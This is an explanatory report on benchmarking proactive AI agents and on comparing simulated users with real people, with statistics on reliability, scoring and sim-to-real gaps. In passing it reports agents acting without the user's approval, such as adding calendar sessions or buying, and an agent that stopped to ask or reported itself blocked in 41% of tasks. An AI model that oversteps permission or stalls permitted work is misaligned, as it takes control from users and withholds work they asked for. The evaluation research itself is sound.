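| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.68 | 55.56 | 70.37 | 62.96 | 92.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.51 | 70.37 | 51.85 | 61.11 | 90.11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.06 | 51.85 | 40.74 | 46.30 | 98.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.07 | 18.52 | 14.81 | 16.67 | 49.59 |
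| Qwen3-32B, trained | 94.44 | 85.19 | 85.19 | 85.19 | 98.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.70 | 3.70 | 0.00 | 1.85 | 47.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 98.15 | 77.78 | 66.67 | 72.23 | 99.33 |

The paper's captions identify Gemini 3 Flash as the best commercial model, but the scores in those captions, 98.15% and 72.22%, belong to Claude Sonnet 4. The models ran without extended reasoning by default, which probably lowered some models' scores.

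In the complex cases, the trained Qwen model is 13 points ahead of Claude. But there are only 54 such cases, of which Qwen passed 46 and Claude 39. A Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For a success share $\hat p$ in *n* cases, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

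with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. That gives about 73–92% for Qwen and 59–82% for Claude.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. Both models faced the same cases, so it is more precise to compare only the cases that one passed and the other failed. Qwen's lead of seven could reflect anything from seven cases that only Qwen passed and none that only Claude passed, to 15 and eight. The lead is significant at the usual 5% level in an exact test only if Claude passed at most one case that Qwen failed. Shi and colleagues report only totals, so the lead is uncertain. The 54 cases also come from just 27 scenarios with two endings each, and an agent that misunderstands a scenario may well fail both. If each model were tested on separate cases, a developer would need about 150 per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

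The drop from simple to complex cases is much better supported, since every model shows it and most of the drops are large. But the complex cases are also longer, as in other tests of changing requests, so length may explain part of the drop.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Later models still misjudge when to help, though no other test measures quite the same thing. Pei and colleagues report that human annotators in HALO accepted 69.75% of Claude Opus 5.5's responses, slightly less than for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) had 17 models search an office worker's simulated mail, chats, calendar and files for outstanding tasks and then carry them out. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 0.698 out of 1.

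### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Every complex score in the table corresponds to a whole number of passed cases, which is what a single run per case would produce. A single run can't distinguish an agent that always passes the same 85% of cases from one that has an 85% chance in each. With *k* independent runs of a case and a success probability *p*, the agent passes

$$\text{at least once: } 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{every time: } p^k$$

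For *p* = 0.85 and four runs, these are 99.9% and 52.2%. The first agent would score 85% on both.

Most agents fall between the two. In PARE, the simulated phone environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 42.0% of runs. With the same chance of success in every scenario, it would have succeeded at least once in 89% of them and every time in 3%. The actual figures were 60.8% and 18.2%, so it succeeded reliably in some scenarios and almost never in others.

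Tests that give partial credit can make the same comparison. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), by Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, has 200 tasks, such as planning a family trip over several simulated weeks. Each task has a median of 58 weighted checks. The world sometimes changes without the agent being told, for example when an airline delays a flight. Each model attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 5 earned 32.5% of the available credit on average, 41.2% counting only its best attempt at each task and 23.8% counting only its worst. DeepSeek V4 Pro varied less, with 24.7% for its best attempts and 17.7% for its worst, mainly because it seldom did well.

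Repeating a run doesn't replace testing on enough tasks. In AutoBuddy, Claude Opus 5.5's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.002 over three runs, and Claude Opus 5 was close behind with a score of 0.680. But all those runs used the same 120 tasks, and a different 120 could easily reverse the order of the two models.

A follow-up agent needs to be even more reliable than these figures suggest, because it has to judge many updates for each customer. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly stayed silent in 79 of ChronosBench's 81 simple negative cases. At that rate, if errors are independent, it would have only a 47% chance of sending no unwanted messages across 30 unsuitable updates.

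### How much of the score is the script

A ChronosBench run ends in failure if the agent's reply isn't valid JSON (a standard data format), lacks a required field or fills one in incorrectly. The agent gets two retries if its reply is unreadable. Invalid replies were the main reason for Gemini 3 Pro's failures in complex cases. Its action accuracy was still 98.11%, presumably because an unreadable reply contains no action to mark as wrong.

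The longer conversations don't explain the collapse. A simple case takes the agent about six replies and a complex one about nine. Even if every failure in the simple cases had been a format error, the same error rate per reply would make only about 7% of complex runs fail, but Gemini failed 54%. Something about the later replies must have made the format harder to keep. The cause is worth finding, because a company could probably fix the problem with a few lines of code. Gemini's score is therefore weak evidence of whether it can follow a change of mind. Pei and colleagues leave unreadable replies out of HALO, which avoids this confusion but hides a fault that would matter in a product. A developer can report both the share of runs that ended in format errors and the completion rate among the rest.

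Some actions counted as errors are sensible but depart from the expected path. After its first search, the agent should normally present the products and do nothing else. If the user has already stated all her conditions and no product fits, setting a reminder immediately would save her a message, but the scoring scripts may mark it as premature. An agent also loses accuracy if it closes a task correctly but leaves the old conditions in its record.

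Action accuracy and the share of cases that end correctly can differ widely. In simple cases, 48.31% of untrained Qwen3-32B's actions counted as correct, but 74.07% of its cases ended as they should. Action accuracy helps locate the turns where an agent departs from the script, but someone has to read those turns to decide whether the agent or the script was wrong.

The trained models had an advantage here because they learned from 1,052 dialogues that follow the same conventions as the test, and GPT-4.1 played the user in both. The test covers other domains, so the models can't have memorised the answers, but they had seen when to search, when to take no action and how a satisfied user says goodbye.

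The most striking example is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. About an hour of training raised its score in complex cases from 1.85% to 72.23%, level with Claude Sonnet 4. Much of what it had lacked was probably the format and the expected sequence of actions, since an hour of training is unlikely to have made it as good as Claude at understanding customers. The comparison with GPT-4.1 supports this explanation. GPT-4.1 also wrote the agent's side of the training dialogues, yet the trained Qwen model, which learned only from replies that had passed a quality check, beat it by 24 points.

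On the other hand, explaining the conventions in the prompt achieved little. Shi and colleagues gave the commercial models extra instructions, such as to take no action when the user says thanks. With the same instructions, the untrained Qwen3-32B's score in complex cases fell from 16.67% to 11.11%, a difference of three cases. So training did teach the trained models something that a longer prompt did not. A fairer comparison would give the commercial models several complete example dialogues. The trained models could also be tested more strictly on the same task with a different set of actions, using a test written by other people and another model as the user.

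### Separate scores for ability, timing and trust

ChronosBench marks each case right or wrong, so it can't score different errors separately, such as misreading a price and messaging the user at three in the morning. It doesn't penalize the late message at all. Oh and colleagues give separate scores in Proactivity-Gym, which has ten scenarios lasting seven to ten simulated days. Each scenario runs three times with each of its three users, so each of the 23 combinations of model and agent software gets 90 runs.

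**Task capability** runs from 0 to 100 and measures the quality of the work. A program checks whether the agent found the necessary information, produced the required output and respected limits on its content. Two language models judge whether the work is correct and complete. The score for a task is the average of whichever components apply:

$$\text{TC} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} s_k$$

Here *K* is the set of those components and $s_k$ is the score on component *k*. A good suggestion gets full marks even if the user would have let the agent act, because a different score covers the choice between suggesting and acting.

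Each **temporal allocation** scenario tests one decision, in which two tasks compete for the same time or resource. In the shopping scenario, Jordan has 20 minutes for a phone session on Tuesday morning. Reviewing the monitor purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing a warranty takes 20. Orders close at noon, but Jordan can add the warranty at any time in the next 30 days. The agent gets credit only if it both deals with the purchase and puts the warranty off until Sunday.

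**Trust** has two measures. One is the share of tasks in which the agent went as far as this user wanted, whether that meant preparing something, suggesting it or doing it. The other is the two language models' rating, from 1 to 5, of how trustworthy the agent appears.

The table shows some of the results. OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex are the agent software, and the models ran without extended reasoning.

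| Model and software | Capability | Chose the urgent task | Put off the other | Timing score | Went as far as the user wanted | Judged trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 84.4% | 65.0% | 62.2% | 50.5% | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 73.3% | 43.9% | 41.1% | 54.3% | 4.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 74.4% | 27.2% | 25.6% | 51.6% | 3.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 50.0 | 52.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 51.3% | 3.99 |
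| Qwen 3.5 27B, OpenClaw | 44.6 | 57.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 3.52 |

Claude Opus 5 averages 65.1 for capability and 51.7% for timing. Its timing scores on the two kinds of software differ by 21 points, so a timing score for the model means little unless the report also gives the kind of software. The timing score is also based on only ten different decisions, each worth ten points, however often the agent repeats them.

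The timing score requires the agent to put off the less urgent task explicitly. Across all 23 combinations, agents chose the urgent task in 44.3% of runs but explicitly put off the other in only 10.8%. An agent that dealt with the purchase and would have raised the warranty on Sunday, but didn't mention it, gets the same zero as one that forgot about it. The low scores therefore don't show that agents usually choose the wrong task. The judges also aren't fully reliable on this point. They agreed on 89.7% of the decisions, but since most runs fail, they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.44.

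Separate scores are worthwhile because agents that do good work often act at a bad time or overstep. Across all runs, capability had a correlation of 0.31 with timing, 0.34 with going as far as the user wanted, and 0.70 with judged trust. The language models seem to have given high trust ratings to agents that worked well, largely regardless of whether they had permission, while the people in the same paper's study were much less forgiving.

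Oh and colleagues suggest combining the scores in a weighted sum, but the choice of weights can change which agent scores highest. Claude Opus 5 scores better on capability and timing when it runs in OpenClaw, and it respects the user's wishes more often when it runs in Claude Code. If capability and timing share the remaining weight equally, the Claude Code version scores higher overall only when respecting the user's wishes has more than about 77% of the total weight. Publishing the separate scores lets readers choose their own weights.

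AutoBuddy shows how much a combined score can conceal. Its end-to-end score gives an agent credit for each real task it finds and completes, with no penalty for imaginary tasks. Grok 4.7 came fourth of 17 models with 0.635, although in each run it wrongly reopened about 68 requests that the user or a colleague had already dealt with. GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% of the real tasks and raised few false ones, but came seventh with 0.541 because it stopped to ask or reported itself blocked in 41% of the tasks it started. An office worker might well prefer it to Grok. Chen and colleagues also report results for finding and completing tasks separately, so readers can see the difference. *Proactive Personal Assistant Benchmark* similarly keeps two scores, because a model can produce a plausible document that misses an unstated requirement, or ask good questions and still deliver incomplete work.

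HALO's annotators accept both useful help and well-judged silence, so Pei and colleagues can split a difference in overall score into accepted help and accepted silence. At 623 moments in the scenarios where both models had responded, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 28.9 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. As a result, it gained 5.9 points in accepted help but lost 20.7 in accepted silence. ChronosBench's two branches allow a rougher version of this analysis. In the complex cases, GPT-4.1 does better than Claude Sonnet 4 in the positive branch and much worse in the negative one, though mistakes made before the last update affect both figures.

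ChronosBench doesn't measure cost or speed, because its monitor wakes the agent whenever there is something to look at. In SentinelBench, the agent has to watch for changes itself. Maldaner and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 either a tool that pauses for a fixed time or one that waits until the page changes in a specified way. On tasks stretched to as long as 40 minutes, the agent with the fixed pause passed 56 of 100 at a median cost of $4.65 per task. The agent that waited for a page change passed 69 at $0.48. Its median reaction delay was longer, at 55 seconds instead of 39, which hardly matters when monitoring a washing machine but could matter when buying concert tickets. Most failures with the fixed pause occurred because the agent gave up before the event happened.

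## Checking simulated users against people

An agent's score on a scripted test measures how well it handles the simulated user. A developer has to replace the simulator with people and compare the results to find out whether the agent would do as well with customers. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how simulated and real users behave, and between the test results they produce. SimGym's mixed record against real customers and the effect of swapping PARE's user model are reasons to expect such a gap.

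### Early comparisons for recommenders

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (Yoon, He and colleagues, 2024) uses five tasks to compare simulated users with people who had discussed or rated films online. The simulated users, run on three OpenAI models that are now old, had to choose films to talk about, say whether they liked a film, describe it, ask for recommendations, and accept or reject them.

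The models kept naming the same famous titles. The films people mentioned in Reddit conversations were as varied as random picks from about 3,400 equally likely titles. When GPT-4 played a user described only by a name, such as "Ms. Guzman", its films were as varied as picks from 27 titles. That number rose to about 720 when the prompt included a film that a real user had mentioned.

The simulated users also tended to like everything. Yoon and colleagues asked 100 of them about each film and compared the share who liked it with the film's average rating. For GPT-4 and well-known films, the correlation was 0.24, but it rose to 0.75 when the prompt also said how picky the user was about films. A surname gives a model no reason to produce a dislike, whereas a mix of picky and easy-going users will disagree about a mediocre film. These correlations use population averages, so they don't show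 that any one simulated user has believable tastes.

The simulated users' requests were also too general. One person who mentioned *Taxi Driver* and *Joker* wanted more films about loneliness or depression. GPT-3.5, which had to mention the same two films, asked for a "gripping psychological thriller". An agent could watch for new films that meet the first request, but hundreds of films would match the second.

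### The same tasks with people and simulators

The largest comparison of simulated users with people for agents that use tools is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play customers contacting a shop or an airline in 165 τ-bench tasks. Each participant read the instructions that the simulator normally gets, chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. Three people did each task, which produced 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

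The researchers compared behaviour in four dimensions, each with several measures that a program can count:

| Dimension | One of its measures | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of at most three words | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Messages with "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
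| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that change approach, for example with "instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing him typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" when the agent asked for a name and postcode, and later wasn't sure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, confirmed the order number and the refund method, and finished in three turns.

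Another customer wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago, but the agent found the wrong booking. The person playing the customer answered "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a trip between Seattle and Dallas. A simulated shopper that goes along with the agent's mistakes in this way might accept a washing machine she never wanted, which is a good reason to have code decide whether she accepts a recommendation.

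The fourth dimension is less precise than its name suggests, because the program counts words such as "instead" in every message, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine these measures into an index from 0 to 100. For each measure *m*, they compare the simulator's value $M_m$ with the human value $H_m$:

$$\text{Dice}_m = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M_m, H_m)}{M_m + H_m}$$

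Equal values score 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or 48 out of 100, and its share of very short messages scores 7. $D_1$ to $D_4$ are the average scores for the four dimensions.

The fifth component compares how often the agent succeeds. The researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

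Here $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks in group *b*, *N* is the total number of tasks, and the two $\hat p$ are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent solves 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones with the simulator, and it solves 80% and 50% with people. Both averages are 65%, but the calibration error is 0.10.

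The sixth component, Eval, compares survey answers. It is 100 minus the average difference between the model's ratings and people's, as a percentage of the scale. The index is the plain average of all six:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

The first row below compares the three groups of participants with each other, which gives a realistic maximum:

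| Who plays the user | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
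| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 has the highest index of the 31 models. A more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulator, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. UserLM-8B also does badly, despite being trained specifically to write like a user.

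The index alone is a poor basis for choosing a simulator to test agents. Style accounts for about seven points of the 16.7-point gap between DeepSeek and people, and the agent's success rates account for less than one. Style includes politeness and the use of dashes, which hardly matter when testing whether an agent notices that a washing machine has become cheaper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is near the bottom of the index, but the agent's success rates with it predicted those with people as well as success rates with other people did.

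The 97.4 for people's ratings also looks too high, because strangers who each had their own conversation with the agent would rarely agree so closely on a survey. If the true figure were 75, the index for people would be about 89, still far above any model's.

### Easier customers and higher scores

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the user, with a highest success rate of 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in "easy mode" because they volunteer information and cooperate when something goes wrong.

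Role-play may explain some of the difference. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller study of the same kind, *Lost in Simulation*, and read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Participants can overlook some of their instructions, a mistake real customers can't make because they have none. But real customers also forget order numbers and misunderstand questions, and neither study can separate these ordinary mistakes from those caused by role-play.

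An agent's lower success rate with simulated users doesn't prove that they are realistic. The agent did worse with all four specialised user models than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following the instructions. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

The success rate comes from τ-bench's automatic check, which mainly compares the final database with the correct one. The participants often disagreed with it. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check can reject a good solution, but a customer can also leave happy without knowing that her refund went to the wrong card. An answer key for a follow-up agent will produce similar disagreements if it treats a flexible price limit as fixed.

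A language model cannot replace people in answering the survey either. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations, it scored the agent higher than the participants did, by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance, but it gave task success slightly lower ratings.

Several choices limit how far these results apply. The participants were mostly native English speakers in one country, and an automatic filter removed conversations with poor role-play. An author labelled 51 conversations by hand and judged 40 acceptable, but the filter had rejected six of those 40, so it may have removed some unusual but genuine behaviour. The researchers repeated the simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and got a similar ranking of five simulators, but the human participants had talked only to GPT-5.2. Most importantly, τ-bench doesn't test how customers respond to a message that arrives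 nine days later about something they had stopped thinking about.

### Making the simulator more human

One possible remedy is to describe human behaviour in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a new prompt that told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
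|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages that express emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite and held back more at the start, as intended, but it also became too uncertain and showed less emotion. The index fell by 6.3 points. Nearly four of these come from the reaction dimension, where the formula heavily penalises small drops in rare behaviour. A fall from 1.3% to 0.7% of messages lowers the reaction score by 30 points. The increase in calibration error is more worrying, because it means the agent's results with simulated users moved further from its results with people. This was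 one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work, but a developer would need to measure its effect to know whether it helps.

Detailed profiles have done better. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on maths problems or on documents such as emails and blog posts. The participants rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the same users, and another language model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. Each task gave 27 average ratings to compare, one for each of the nine assistants at each of three levels of maths difficulty or on each of three types of document.

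| | Correlation with people's ratings, no profile | With the best profile |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Writing documents | 0.55 | 0.70 |

These are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. Which details about the user helped depended on the task. For maths, they were mainly about how the student interacts, such as the length of her messages and whether she asks for clarification. For documents, the simulator did best when it had all the details, which covered the user's background, her preferences for the text and her way of writing. The simulation cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

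A developer writing profiles for a new test will probably see a smaller benefit, because Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulator then had to reproduce. If a poor tutor left a student confused, the profile could describe her as struggling with the topic, and the simulated student would start out confused too. The profile may therefore have partly reflected the assistant's quality. In the writing task, people also gave seven of the nine assistants similar ratings, so much of the agreement may come from recognising the two weak ones.

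People also disagree with each other. When two participants wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point in 41.9% of pairs. A conversation therefore has no single human rating for a simulator to match, and comparing simulated ratings with human ones makes sense only for averages.

### Different groups of users

A simulator can match customers on average but still simulate a particular group inaccurately. Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play customers in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Most groups had about 40 participants, and each person did four tasks.

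In the United States, the researchers compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of the first group's tasks and 39.4% of the second's. The difference remained significant after they accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulator also predicted results less well for the Black speakers, with a calibration error of 0.203 compared with 0.117. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

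The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for speakers of the other dialect. The study doesn't establish whether dialect caused the difference, because participants reported their own dialect and the groups may have approached the role-play differently. A developer could test the effect of dialect alone by writing the same messages in both dialects and giving them to the agent.

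Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulators make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

Some of this pattern is bound to appear because the researchers selected the tasks by their results in five simulated runs and then used the same results for the comparison. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks would have looked easier in a second set of simulated runs too. The selection also fixed the simulator's average success rate at 50%, almost exactly the rate for speakers of Standard American English. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by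 defining difficulty as the average over all their simulators.

### How people react to an agent's initiative

Of these human studies, only the one by Oh and colleagues deals with proactive agents. Its 30 participants (24 students and six professionals) read scenarios instead of using an agent. Nearly all of them had used AI agents before.

Four of the scenarios followed an agent over a simulated week. In one, a user taking a language class wants to approve every review session before the agent adds it to her calendar. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking, at a time when she is free, and tells her afterwards. The participants rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7.

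The agent always did its work correctly, so only its respect for the user's wishes varied. Trust fell more when an agent stopped respecting those wishes than it rose when an agent started respecting them. When an agent overstepped once and then behaved well again, participants rated its last action 4.71 for appropriateness, but their trust in the agent fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43.

Participants forgave an agent more easily for asking too often than for asking too rarely. In some comparisons, one agent did flawless work but ignored the user's wishes about approval, while the other followed those wishes but left something out. When the user wanted to approve everything, participants chose the agent that followed her wishes 68.3% of the time. When she had told the agent to act alone, they chose the one that did so only 15.0% of the time and otherwise preferred the flawless agent that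 kept asking. A follow-up agent that buys a discounted machine without permission is therefore likely to lose more trust than one that asks unnecessarily.

The language models that judged trust in Proactivity-Gym were much less sensitive to such violations. Across all runs, their ratings correlated at just 0.23 with whether the agent had respected the user's wishes. This evidence is indirect because the people and the models judged different material. Giving the models the same four week-long scenarios as the people would be an easy and much better test. Until then, a developer should use code to check permissions and rely on people to judge trust.

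### Faulty requests and changes of mind in real sessions

Scripted users in Drift-Bench++ make faulty requests and change their minds. To see whether real users do too, Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions over ten weeks on an unnamed commercial agent platform. Each session had at least two messages from the user, since users can only correct or change a request after making it. Two language models from different families judged whether later messages repaired, revised or changed the earlier request. Approvals, answers to the agent's questions and ordinary next steps didn't count.

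The researchers kept only the cases in which both models agreed, and 23.7% of those sessions contained a faulty request or a change. All four families of faults and all four kinds of change occurred. The affected sessions needed more tool calls and received lower quality scores than comparable sessions without such problems. Difficult tasks could cause both the misunderstandings and the extra work, so the comparison doesn't prove that one caused the other.

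The behaviours in the script do appear in the logs, but this doesn't show that the script uses them as often as real users do. Every Drift-Bench++ case starts with a faulty request, which is sensible in a stress test but would exaggerate the problem in a forecast of everyday performance. The judges could detect a change of mind only if the user mentioned it, so someone who silently decided against a purchase and never wrote again would look like a satisfied customer. Such users may be the most important case for an agent that sends follow-ups weeks later. Nobody outside the company can recheck the labels, because the platform's rules prevent the researchers from releasing the sessions.

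### How to run a human check

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. For a follow-up agent, the check could work like this:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** Include every domain, easy and hard cases, and both branches. Measure difficulty in separate runs, so that lucky or unlucky results don't distort the comparison.
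2. **Recruit people who resemble the customers**, and report who they are. Some should play the scripted user. Others should bring a real need and write down their conditions before they talk to the agent.
3. **Keep the agent fixed.** People and simulator should face the same model version, prompt, tools and products.
4. **Divide the human conversations before reading them.** Use one part to improve the simulator and lock the other away for the final test. No person or scenario should appear in both parts.
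5. **Compare behaviour.** Count how many conditions users reveal in the first message, how often they accept a suitable offer, and how often they refuse for a reason outside the script.
6. **Compare outcomes.** Report the agent's success by difficulty and by branch, and keep users' own ratings separate.
7. **Compare rankings.** Repeat the check with at least two other agents and see whether people and simulator put them in the same order.

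At least some participants should wait the full time before the follow-up. A participant who gets it after nine minutes still remembers her price limit, but after nine days she may have forgotten it or bought something else. In the negative branch, the user has no message to rate, so the researcher can show her the unsuitable products afterwards and ask whether she would have wanted to hear about any of them.

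A check of this kind needs more people than developers might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8%, a developer needs about 160 independent conversations with people and as many with the simulator. Rankings need at least as much care. In this invented example, each agent has 100 conversations of each kind:

| Agent | Success with simulated users | Success with people |
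|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 66% |
| B | 76% | 70% |
| C | 61% | 48% |

The simulator overrates all three agents but correctly ranks C last. It ranks A above B, whereas B did better with people. With 100 conversations each, a four-point difference could easily be chance, so the developer can reject C but needs more human conversations to choose between A and B.

If the developer uses the locked conversations to find and fix a fault in the simulator, those conversations become part of the set used for improvement. The revised simulator then needs a final test with new people.
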